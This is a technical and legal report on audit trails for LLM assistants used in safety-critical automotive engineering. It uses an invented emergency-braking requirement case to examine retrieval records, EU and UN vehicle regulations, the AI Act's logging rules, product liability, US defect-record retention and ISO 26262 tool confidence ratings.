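# Audit trails for LLM assistants in safety-critical automotive engineering

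## What an engineering assistant does and what its audit trail records

Vehicle makers and their suppliers use assistants built on large language models (LLMs) to search standards, draft requirements, support hazard analyses and write code and tests. An LLM is a program that continues an input text one word fragment at a time, using probabilities learned in training. An inference is one run of the model on one assembled input, producing one output. An audit trail for such an assistant is a time-ordered, linked and protected set of records that lets someone who was not present reconstruct an inference and its consequences.

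An audit trail is needed because a sentence drafted by an assistant can become a requirement, and engineers may then base code and tests for a braking system on it. The sentence doesn't show which documents were in the model's input, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Unless the software keeps records as it runs, nobody can later establish how the sentence was produced.

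### From the question to the engineer's decision

A general-purpose model was not trained on a company's internal specifications, so an engineering assistant usually depends on retrieval, a search that selects passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's input. This setup is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A passage, often called a chunk, is a piece of a document that the software indexes and retrieves as a unit.

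*Adopting RAG for LLM-Aided Future Vehicle Design* (Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and simple case, a chatbot that answers engineers' questions about compliance with automotive standards. The software first splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the 32 chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A slower and more accurate model then compares the question with each of the 32 and keeps the best three. The software puts the question and only those three chunks of the documents into a prompt, and the LLM writes an answer.

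Their test had five questions on ISO 26262-1, the vocabulary part of the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A correct answer earned one point if the reasoning was also correct and half a point if it wasn't. GPT-4o scored 4.5, and three models that a company could run on its own hardware scored between 1.5 and 2. Five questions are too few to rank models, and all four models are old by now. The half points still matter for record-keeping because an engineer who sees only a correct answer can't tell whether the reasoning behind it was wrong.

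Newer assistants also call tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request to run a function, such as a database query or a test. The surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, so one question can set off several inferences. Software engineers call the record of one user request from start to finish a trace, and each timed step within it a span.

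*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant of this kind that the supplier AUMOVIO has tried out. The assistant has three tools: one generates a function, one edits existing code, and one, named verify, checks code against rule sets. A model in the developer's editor decides which tool a task needs, and a second, specialised model writes the code. Developers can also start verify by hand. Zinovyeva and colleagues included this option because the model that produced a piece of code is poorly placed to judge whether that code needs further checking.

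*Automotive Engineering-Centric Agentic AI Workflow Framework* (Son, Liu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a workflow for Siemens in which an engineer makes the final decision. When an optimiser fails to find a workable suspension geometry, the assistant looks up similar past cases and proposes ranked remedies, which the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects. Such decisions can easily go unrecorded. AUMOVIO's two-week pilot with nine developers collected no usage data and kept no record of whether developers committed the generated code or how much they edited it first. Its only evidence is a closing survey, which shows that verify was narrowly the most-used tool but not what happened to any individual function the assistant wrote.

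### Where assistants enter vehicle development

A team developing a safety-related vehicle function broadly works from hazard analysis through requirements, design, code and tests to release, often returning to earlier stages. Each stage produces work products, which are the documents, models, code or test results that the process requires. At agreed points, the team approves a set of work products and freezes it as a baseline for later work to refer to. ISO 26262 sets out this process in detail, including how much confidence engineers need in a software tool before they rely on its output.

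Hazard analysis comes first. Engineers consider a malfunction, such as unintended acceleration, in different driving situations. They rate each combination of malfunction and situation for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avert harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management suffices. The level determines how strict the later safety requirements must be.

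In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases of this task from industrial projects, reserved 1,000 for testing and compared nine models. The best score for assigning the ASIL was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than rating risk, though even in exploration the best score for correctly identifying the hazardous event's causal chain was only 0.2. When the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Only the prompting differed, so a record of the rating without the prompt omits something that can change the result.

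LLM assistants are attractive for requirements work because of its volume. Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, report that a single vehicle has hundreds of thousands of requirements. They also surveyed partners of their research project. All nine respondents used generative AI, mostly for code, but only one reported using it for requirements. Petrovic and colleagues attribute the gap to confidentiality, since most of the tools were commercial services and companies hesitate to send their requirements outside. Some carmakers are further along with search over internal documents. Chambers, in *Toyota develops new models faster with AI agents powered by Azure*, reports that Toyota's O-Beya system answers engineers' questions from past design reports, regulatory information and documents that veteran engineers wrote by hand.

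Later in the process, the output of one stage becomes the input of the next. Comments in AUMOVIO's code cite requirement identifiers, and the assistant's software replaces each identifier with the full requirement text from the requirements database before the model writes the function. A wrong number in the requirement therefore becomes part of the model's instructions. Tests generated from requirements can inherit errors in the same way. *A Fully Automated, Deployment-Aware Testing Pipeline for IoT-Based Automotive Applications* (2026) cites an evaluation in which a model turned 32 of 36 requirements into executable test scenarios that needed no correction, with one to five minutes of human review per requirement. Such a review can catch a scenario that doesn't match its requirement, but it is much less likely to catch an error in the requirement itself, because the scenario will match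 the faulty requirement.

The best evidence of how far companies have got with keeping such records comes from neighbouring industries. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, held focus groups and brainstorming sessions with ten senior experts from four companies that write embedded software, which runs on dedicated controllers inside machines. The companies work in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery; none is listed as automotive. Some already treat prompts as engineering artefacts. One keeps its instruction files in a version control system and shares them among all developers, so that their assistants start from the same text. But a participant from that company, discussing whether it stores the prompts and a fingerprint of the model behind each result, said "there's no process for that yet".

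Another participant described the long-term problem by saying, "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM". A company can archive a compiler and run it again, but a hosted model stays with a vendor, who, as a third participant complained, can change it or the terms of access at any time. With a hosted model, the company therefore has to rely on stored inputs and outputs instead of an archived tool. The sample was only ten people, and Sun and Staron recruited them because they were already involved in adopting generative AI, so their employers probably keep better records than most.

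### What separates an audit trail from other records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts, such as model versions and configurations, with organisational ones, such as approvals and waivers. The organisational facts do most to distinguish it from other records. Tools that track machine-learning experiments log data versions and settings in fine detail, but developers built them for their own use, and they usually leave out who approved a change and why. Model cards and similar documents describe a system at one moment and then go out of date. The paper covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its monitoring in use. An engineering assistant's audit trail needs to link the same kinds of facts at a smaller scale, down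 to each inference and the decision an engineer made on it.

An ordinary application log records too little to serve as an audit trail. Programmers design it to keep a service running, so it may show that a request came in at 10:42, took four seconds and ended without an error, but not which revision of a specification the search returned. The operator may also delete it after a few weeks. A chat history preserves the question and answer as the user saw them, but it typically omits the instructions that the software added before the question, the passages that the search considered and dropped, and the exact model version. It also does not show whether the answer ended up in a work product. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging prompts, context, model identifiers and the reports of code checkers, none of which a chat window shows in full.

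The audit trail in this report includes only records of how engineers arrived at what they built, not records of how a vehicle behaved on the road. An event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash, produces the second kind. Language models now run in cars too. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Audi bringt Microsoft 365 ins Auto*, reports on an assistant that is meant to let Audi drivers write e-mails and join video meetings. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes automotive uses of LLMs that range from voice recognition for infotainment to proposals for steering the vehicle. These uses also include hazard analysis before a vehicle goes into service, which is development work, so the use of an LLM does not by itself determine whether a record belongs in the audit trail.

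### A worked example: REQ-217

The following invented case is the common example from here on. A software engineer at a supplier is working on automated emergency braking, the function that brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver does not react. The engineer asks the assistant to draft a software requirement that limits the latency, or delay, between the decision to brake and the moment the brake command reaches the brake controller. The assistant's search returns five passages.

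| Passage | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN Regulation No. 152 | Test speeds for emergency braking |
| 2 | Internal interface specification, revision C | Latency limit of 150 ms |
| 3 | Hazard analysis of the braking function | Safety goal for emergency braking |
| 4 | Company guideline | Rules for wording requirements |
| 5 | Earlier vehicle project | A comparable braking requirement, without a latency limit |

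Revision C is out of date. Revision D, now in force, sets the limit at 120 ms, but it is not among the five retrieved passages. On its first run, the model requests a query to the requirements database to check whether a requirement on braking latency already exists. On its second run, it receives the result and requests a query for the higher-level safety requirement to which the new one must link. On its third run, it drafts REQ-217, which requires the brake command to arrive within 150 ms. A reviewer reads the draft, finds it clear and correctly linked, and accepts it. The trace of this request contains one retrieval, three inferences and two tool calls, which led to the reviewer's decision.

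The example uses a number because models are known to get numbers wrong. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers the performance and testing of emergency braking in passenger vehicles, spreads its conditions over clauses and tables that refer to one another. When Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) had models write test scenarios from it in *Think Inside the Chunk*, the models tended to get the structure and wording right but the values wrong, for instance by confusing the limits for loaded and unloaded vehicles. A standard measure of textual similarity could still rate such a scenario at about 0.95 out of 1, so they had to add a separate penalty for wrong values. A person skimming for sense could miss these errors too. The error in REQ-217 is even harder to catch because the model copied the number accurately, so a reviewer who compares the draft with passage 2 will find that they agree.

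Automatic checks later in the process would not necessarily catch the error either. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, Petrovic and Knoll (2026) describe a toolchain that turns safety guidelines into formal rules. For example, "e1 before 100" means that step e1 may take at most 100 milliseconds. A conventional program then checks the design against these rules. The check is reliable only as far as the rules are correct. If the rule wrongly sets the limit at 150 ms, a design that needs 140 ms passes even though it violates the current interface specification.

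An engineer debugging the assistant uses the records of REQ-217 to find out why it produced 150 ms. Revision D may have been missing from the index, or the search may have found it but ranked it too low. The draft looks the same in both cases, so the engineer needs the state of the index and the list of candidates to tell which happened. The reviewer has to decide, before accepting the draft, whether it is right and whether the documents in force support it. Besides the text of passage 2, the reviewer needs to see that the passage comes from revision C and that a later revision exists.

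The third reader comes last, perhaps years after release. This may be an assessor, who judges whether a project's processes and evidence meet a standard, or an authority responsible for type approval, the certification that a vehicle type meets the regulations before it goes on sale. Either one asks whether the company followed its own process, including who accepted REQ-217, on what evidence, and whether the records have changed since the software wrote them. What the law entitles an authority to see is a separate matter. By the time these readers ask, the supplier will have rebuilt the index many times and the vendor may have withdrawn the model, so the answers depend on what the supplier stored on the day the reviewer accepted the draft.

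## Which laws reach the assistant's records

None of the vehicle, AI and liability laws discussed here requires a carmaker or supplier to log the inferences of an ordinary engineering assistant, but several can reach such logs once they exist. A law reaches the logs directly if it requires a company to create or keep them. It reaches them indirectly if the company must keep or hand over something broader that turns out to include the logs, such as the evidence behind a risk assessment. These laws did not require the supplier in the running example to record how its assistant drafted REQ-217, but it may have to show any record it did keep to an authority or a court.

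### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Carmakers in the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries need approval under a series of UN regulations before they can sell a new vehicle type. The one on cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations. It binds the vehicle manufacturer, which must first satisfy an approval authority that it has a cyber security management system, a set of company-wide processes for finding and treating the risk of attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards when the vehicles are still on the road. The authority then examines each vehicle type, and it must refuse approval if it hasn't received enough information to judge.

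Paragraph 3.3 divides the documentation into two parts. The first part is the formal package, which contains what Annex 1 of the regulation lists, including a description of the vehicle's systems, the outcome of the risk assessment and the countermeasures. The manufacturer submits this package with its application, and the authority must ensure that it stays available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The second part is additional material that the manufacturer may keep itself but must open for inspection at the time of approval. The manufacturer must keep any material it opens for inspection available for the same minimum period.

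Neither part expressly includes prompts, retrieved passages or model versions. An assistant's logs enter the documentation only if the manufacturer relies on them. REQ-217 can matter to cybersecurity, though it looks unrelated. Suppose the car checks a cryptographic signature on every brake command to keep out forged ones, and the security engineers cite the 150 ms limit to argue that there is enough time for the check. REQ-217 then becomes design information supporting the risk assessment, which the manufacturer must document. The trace of the three inferences does not automatically become part of that documentation. But if the manufacturer shows the inspector that trace as evidence for the limit, the ten-year duty applies to the trace too, so it's worth deciding before an inspection which records to show.

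Some researchers interpret the cybersecurity rules more broadly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity engineering standard, as already requiring end-to-end traceability. The paper's own idea of accountability for AI agents includes traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs and documented changes to an agent's memory or knowledge.

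The regulation only partly supports the claim by Al-Refai and colleagues, because it covers the vehicle's security documentation but not the inferences behind it. Under paragraph 5.1.1, the authority checks that the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through its supply chain and has documented the risk assessment, test results and countermeasures. A reader should therefore be able to trace a threat to the measure against it and then to a test. The paragraph doesn't require a link from a sentence in the risk assessment back to the software that drafted it. The logging that the regulation requires is for detecting attacks on vehicles and analysing them afterwards.

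The link to ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't change this. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) that the regulation maps closely to that standard, but this doesn't turn every recommendation in the standard into law. An amendment is also unlikely to close the gap soon. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rulemaking, lists proposals up to May 2026 on vehicles built in stages, separately approved components and the operators of automated vehicles, but none on records of development tools.

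UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and the processes for managing them. The copy at Lexploria, a legal database, makes the same division between a formal package and material open for inspection, and sets the same ten-year period. This regulation comes closer to an audit trail because the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the approved systems it may affect, and the software versions before and after. For software relevant to an approval, the manufacturer must also keep an auditable register of versions, with data for checking their integrity.

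If the supplier in the example later found the error and the carmaker corrected the limit to 120 ms through an update, these records would show which cars received the new software and why. They would not need to show that a search had returned revision C of the interface specification instead of revision D, because Regulation 156 covers changes from one software version to the next, and the assistant's work was done before the first version.

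Both regulations reach suppliers mostly through contracts. Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers, and it may decide that this includes access to their development records. Suppliers' trade secrets have some protection, because UNECE requires that any know-how a manufacturer or supplier reveals for the checks be kept confidential.

### What an authority can request later

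*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the broader framework for approving vehicles in the EU. Its own retention duties apply to certificates and do not cover an assistant's logs. A manufacturer must keep the approval certificate and its attachments for ten years after a vehicle's approval ceases to be valid, or five years for a system, component or separate technical unit. It must also keep a copy of each vehicle's certificate of conformity for ten years from the date of manufacture.

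Market surveillance authorities, which check vehicles already on sale, have much wider power. Article 8(8) obliges them to require the documentation and technical specifications they consider necessary, "including access to software and algorithms". If an authority investigated late braking, it could plausibly decide that it needed to know where the latency limit came from and request the trace of REQ-217. The article does not require anyone to have produced such a trace. It is addressed to "economic operators", a group that includes manufacturers, importers and distributors. A supplier with no approval of its own may fall outside that group, so the authority would probably start with the carmaker.

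Manufacturers' duties in the last years of a vehicle's life are not entirely clear. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN's working party on automated vehicles for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production, including those in Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany also raised the problem of manufacturers that have closed and can no longer fulfil these duties. A carmaker that relies on a supplier to keep the assistant's logs runs a similar risk if the supplier closes.

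### Why the AI Act's logging articles do not normally apply

Of the laws considered here, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging of an AI system's operation, and only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act assigns logging duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A supplier that builds an assistant for its own engineers is normally both.

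The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The AAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical and quality-management documentation for ten years after the system enters the market or service, but that requirement does not cover the logs of each use.

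The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these four articles apply but not their text. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists the two main EU vehicle-approval regulations as points 18 and 19, both in Section B. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the Act. In the amended version, only Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to them without further conditions, and the logging articles are not among these.

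Accounts of the Act often omit this exemption. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes many automated-driving components as high-risk under the Act, then discusses logging, documentation and human oversight. The classification may be right, but it doesn't directly impose those duties. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, into account when it adopts certain future acts on vehicles. Vehicle law may therefore one day require logs for an AI system that steers a car.

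An engineering assistant is one step further removed, because it never becomes part of the car. There is still a serious argument that it can be a "safety component". The amended definition includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, and REQ-217 shows how an assistant's error could do so. A new Article 6(1b) also clarifies that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components.

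The opening words of the definition are an obstacle to the argument, because they require "a component of a product or of an AI system". An assistant on an engineer's computer is a tool for designing the braking system, much like a compiler, and the carmaker doesn't install it in the vehicle. Even if a court took the broader view, the product would still be a vehicle, so Article 2(2) would still prevent Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 from applying.

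Companies would do better to rely on these two points than on the Omnibus's new exclusion for assistance tools. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation or quality control, and a company can hardly say that of a tool that helps its engineers rate hazards or write braking requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls the exclusion helpful for businesses that use AI for productivity, and for many office tools it will be.

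### When an assistant would become high-risk

An assistant can also become high-risk because of how it is used, whatever the product. Annex III of the Act lists such uses. Point 4 covers employment and includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Employers may be tempted to use a detailed audit trail for these purposes because it shows who accepted which draft, how long each review took and how often a requirement later needed correction.

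If the supplier feeds its trail into an AI system that ranks reviewers, that system is high-risk. If the ranking system is separate from the assistant, the assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because its logs are used as input. If the supplier builds the ranking into the assistant, evaluating workers becomes one of the assistant's intended purposes, which makes the assistant itself high-risk. A manager who reads the logs without using an AI system is outside this part of the Act, but employment and data-protection law still apply.

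The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. That exemption is unlikely to apply here because it excludes systems that profile people, and automated scoring of someone's performance at work is a standard example of profiling.

A company that bought its assistant and adds such a purpose also becomes the provider under Article 25, with the provider's duties on logs and documentation. The vendor must then give it the necessary information, including known limitations and failure modes, and reasonable technical access. Under the amended article, the vendor doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could then have to keep documentation for ten years on a system whose technical details it can't obtain.

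The duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), they apply to a system already in service by then only after a significant change to its design. Adding a ranking feature after that date would probably count as one. The supplier would then have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and inform the affected workers.

If an assistant falls outside Annex III, little else in the Act affects its records. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's risk class. White & Case advise businesses to keep records of those measures. These would be training records, and the company could comply without logging any inference.

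### The draft standards for AI logging

Article 12 does not specify what an adequate log contains, and two draft standards are meant to do so. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. Once the Commission cites a European standard of this kind in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has its system presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

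*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. The draft lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes, severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft covers who may read, write or delete logs. It prescribes no fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure. It recommends long-term storage only for logs that a regulation or legal purpose requires.

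CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, is for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its table of contents lists requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the logs. Separate clauses cover events that indicate hazardous situations or substantial modifications, and events that help a deployer monitor the system. A long clause on remote biometric identification is not relevant to an engineering office.

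Neither standard was final by mid-2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft international standard, the stage at which the last vote before publication is held. The European draft had reached enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote on the text, which can still change considerably. Its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

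The law doesn't require a company to follow either document for an engineering assistant that isn't high-risk. The company could still use their vocabulary for events instead of inventing its own, and their treatment of human intervention fits the reviewer's decision on REQ-217. But the contents that VDE lists emphasize errors and how the system handled them. In the example, no operation failed and the model copied the number correctly, so a log with every error code but no document revisions would not show the problem.

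### Product liability in the EU

The new EU Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, changes what happens if a company can't or won't produce evidence, though it doesn't require anyone to keep logs either. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. Because the date applies to each individual car, a model developed in 2024 and still in production in 2027 will have some cars under each directive. Records from assistants that engineers used years earlier may therefore matter under the new rules.

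Liability under the directive doesn't depend on negligence. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. They can claim against the manufacturer of the car and the manufacturer of a component whose defect made the car defective. Software counts as a product and can be a component, so the supplier of the emergency-braking software is a possible defendant.

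Article 9 helps the injured person obtain evidence. Suppose a car brakes late and hits a pedestrian, who sues the supplier. If the pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account. It can also require the supplier to present complex evidence clearly. For an audit trail, the supplier could have to turn thousands of lines of log data into a readable account of what the assistant retrieved and who accepted the draft.

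Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the supplier fails to disclose the relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A braking system that misses the performance limits of UN Regulation No. 152 could breach such a requirement. Missing the 120 ms limit in an internal specification would not be a breach by itself, since that limit isn't law.

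The court must also presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely but finds it excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A supplier can do so more easily if it can show how it derived, reviewed and tested the latency limit than if it has only the finished requirement.

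The law is less clear if the supplier deleted the trace years earlier under an ordinary retention schedule. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a deleted trace no longer is. On that reading, deletion alone doesn't trigger the presumption. A court might judge differently if the supplier deleted the trace after learning of the accident, and national rules on destroyed evidence may lead to different results. Until courts decide such cases, a company can't safely assume that a short retention period protects it.

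The trace can hurt or help its owner. It would show that the reviewer of REQ-217 accepted a number from an outdated specification, which the claimant doesn't need to prove but would use. In a variant of the case, the carmaker issues the interface specification and sends revision D too late. A component manufacturer can escape liability if the defect is attributable to the design of the complete product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A trace showing that the assistant retrieved revision C, which was then the newest in the index, would support the supplier's defence.

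The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the manufacturer placed the individual product on the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. For personal injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. A company may need its evidence for that long, although these limits do not require it to keep any.

### The US rule on defect records

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. To support those investigations, NHTSA's record-retention rule, 49 CFR Part 576, requires vehicle manufacturers to keep records containing information about malfunctions that may be related to motor vehicle safety. The rule also covers equipment manufacturers for some records. Manufacturers must keep each record for ten calendar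 years from the date they generated or acquired it. The period was five years until Congress ordered the extension in 2015.

The terms "malfunction" and "records" are both broad. A malfunction includes a flaw or an unintended deviation from design specifications that could foreseeably contribute to an accident or injury. The records include analyses and discussions of malfunctions in internal correspondence, whether electronic or on paper.

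The trace from when the assistant drafted REQ-217 probably falls outside the rule, since nobody was discussing a malfunction. But if a carmaker's engineer later asks an assistant why the cars brake late and gives it warranty reports to compare, the prompt, the retrieved reports and the answer contain information about a possible safety malfunction, and there is no exception for text that a model wrote. Of all the laws here, this is the one most likely to oblige a company to keep an ordinary assistant's records, though only those of such conversations. The manufacturer may transfer records to another storage medium as long as no information is lost, so a short summary of the conversation would not be enough.

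### How long the periods run

The retention periods start from different events. Suppose the reviewer accepts REQ-217 in March 2027 and the carmaker builds the vehicle from 2029 to 2036. Material that the manufacturer opened for inspection under Regulation 155 or 156 must remain available until 2046. If the last car reaches the market in 2036, ordinary liability claims are also possible until 2046. A 2031 conversation about late braking must stay in the US files until 2041. If the supplier kept all its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum, it could delete the trace in September 2027, more than a year before the first car leaves the factory.

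| Regime | Duty | Period | Reach to an engineering assistant's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | The vehicle manufacturer documents risks, countermeasures and tests, and opens further material for inspection | At least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends | Indirect, if the manufacturer uses logs as evidence |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle manufacturer documents software updates and versions, and opens further material for inspection | At least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends | Indirect, if the manufacturer uses logs as evidence |
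| Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | Manufacturers keep certificates; economic operators provide what market surveillance authorities consider necessary | Approval certificates: 10 years after validity ends for vehicles, 5 for systems and components; certificates of conformity: 10 years from manufacture | Indirect, on an authority's request |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider makes a high-risk system able to log events automatically | The system's lifetime | None, unless the assistant becomes high-risk, for instance by evaluating employees |
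| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider of a high-risk system keeps its technical and quality documentation | 10 years after the system enters the market or service | None; covers documentation, not logs |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer of a high-risk system keep its automatic logs | At least 6 months | None, unless the assistant becomes high-risk |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 (drafts in mid-2026) | Voluntary methods for logging AI systems | No general statutory period | None in law; usable as a template |
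| Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | The defendant discloses relevant evidence at its disposal, or the court presumes a defect | No retention duty; claims expire after 10 years, or 25 for slow-appearing injuries | Indirect, through a court order |
| 49 CFR Part 576 (US) | Manufacturers keep records about possible safety malfunctions | 10 calendar years from creation or acquisition | Direct for conversations about such malfunctions; otherwise none |

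## What safety and process standards ask for

The laws above cover vehicles, AI systems and liability, but industry standards govern most of an engineer's daily work. Carmakers usually make these standards binding on suppliers by contract. No standard discussed here expressly requires a company to log every inference an engineering assistant makes, though one non-binding German recommendation comes close. The standards do require companies to control their work products, show that people reviewed them and judge how far they can rely on their tools. An assistant's records can supply much of the evidence that companies have done this.

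### Configuration, change and documentation

Part 8 of the current edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers supporting processes, which apply throughout development. They include configuration management, change management, documentation management and confidence in software tools.

Configuration management tracks the versions of work products and which versions belong together. According to exida, a functional safety consultancy, Part 8 requires a company to be able to identify and reproduce its work products at any time, along with the general conditions of their creation, and to trace how one version differs from another. exida adds that these conditions include equipment, because the latest build environment or test fixture may no longer support an older version of the software.

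For REQ-217, "reproduce" could mean recovering the exact text from the supplier's baseline or having the assistant generate the same text again. The first meaning is more plausible, because the standard also applies to requirements that people write, and nobody can rerun an engineer's drafting. The general conditions of creation would then include the assistant's version, its settings and the state of its document index. They don't obviously include the prompt behind each requirement, so keeping that prompt is good practice but not clearly required by Part 8.

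Under change management, a team analyses the effects of a proposed change to a safety-related work product before an authorised person decides on it. If the supplier discovers revision D and wants to correct REQ-217 to 120 ms, the team has to find everything else that depends on the old limit, including any other requirements the assistant drafted from revision C. A record of which passages went into each inference lets the team search for those requirements. Without it, someone has to reread every requirement that might involve latency.

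Documentation management gives each document an identifiable revision, an author, an approver, a change history and a status such as draft or released. An assistant doesn't fit neatly into these fields. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) warns that authorship and accountability become hard to maintain when nobody can tell generated text from an engineer's own. The supplier can avoid this by naming the engineer who requested REQ-217 as its author and adding a reference to the trace. Part 8 requires only the name, but the reference helps anyone who later wants to know where the number came from.

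### How ISO 26262 rates a software tool

Clause 11 of Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. The company first records the tool's version, configuration and environment, what engineers will use it for, and the highest ASIL involved. It then rates each use.

The first rating is tool impact (TI). A use of a tool is rated TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor let an existing one go undetected. Otherwise, or if the company is unsure, it is rated TI2.

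The second is tool error detection (TD), the company's confidence that its process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but that doesn't mean the tool is reliable. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, says TCL1 means engineers shouldn't trust the tool and must check everything it produces. This describes a tool with high impact and good detection, but not one at TI1, whose errors can't reach the product. Validas also points out that this checking can cost more than qualifying the tool.

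At TCL2 or TCL3, the company must qualify the tool. ISO 26262 lists four methods for this, and each is hard to apply to a hosted LLM.

| Method | What the company has to show | Difficulty with a hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Systematic data on earlier use for the same purpose, including errors | The data count only for the version that produced them |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | The tool's developer followed a suitable process | The vendor may not open its process to customers |
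| Validation of the tool | Tests demonstrate that the tool meets its specified requirements | The same input may produce different outputs |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | The developer applied the relevant parts of such a standard | Vendors don't normally build general-purpose models this way |

The recommended qualification method depends on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool, ISO 26262 highly recommends confidence from use or process evaluation at ASIL A and B, and validation or development to a safety standard at ASIL C and D. For a TCL2 tool, it highly recommends the first two methods at ASIL A to C, and the other two only at ASIL D.

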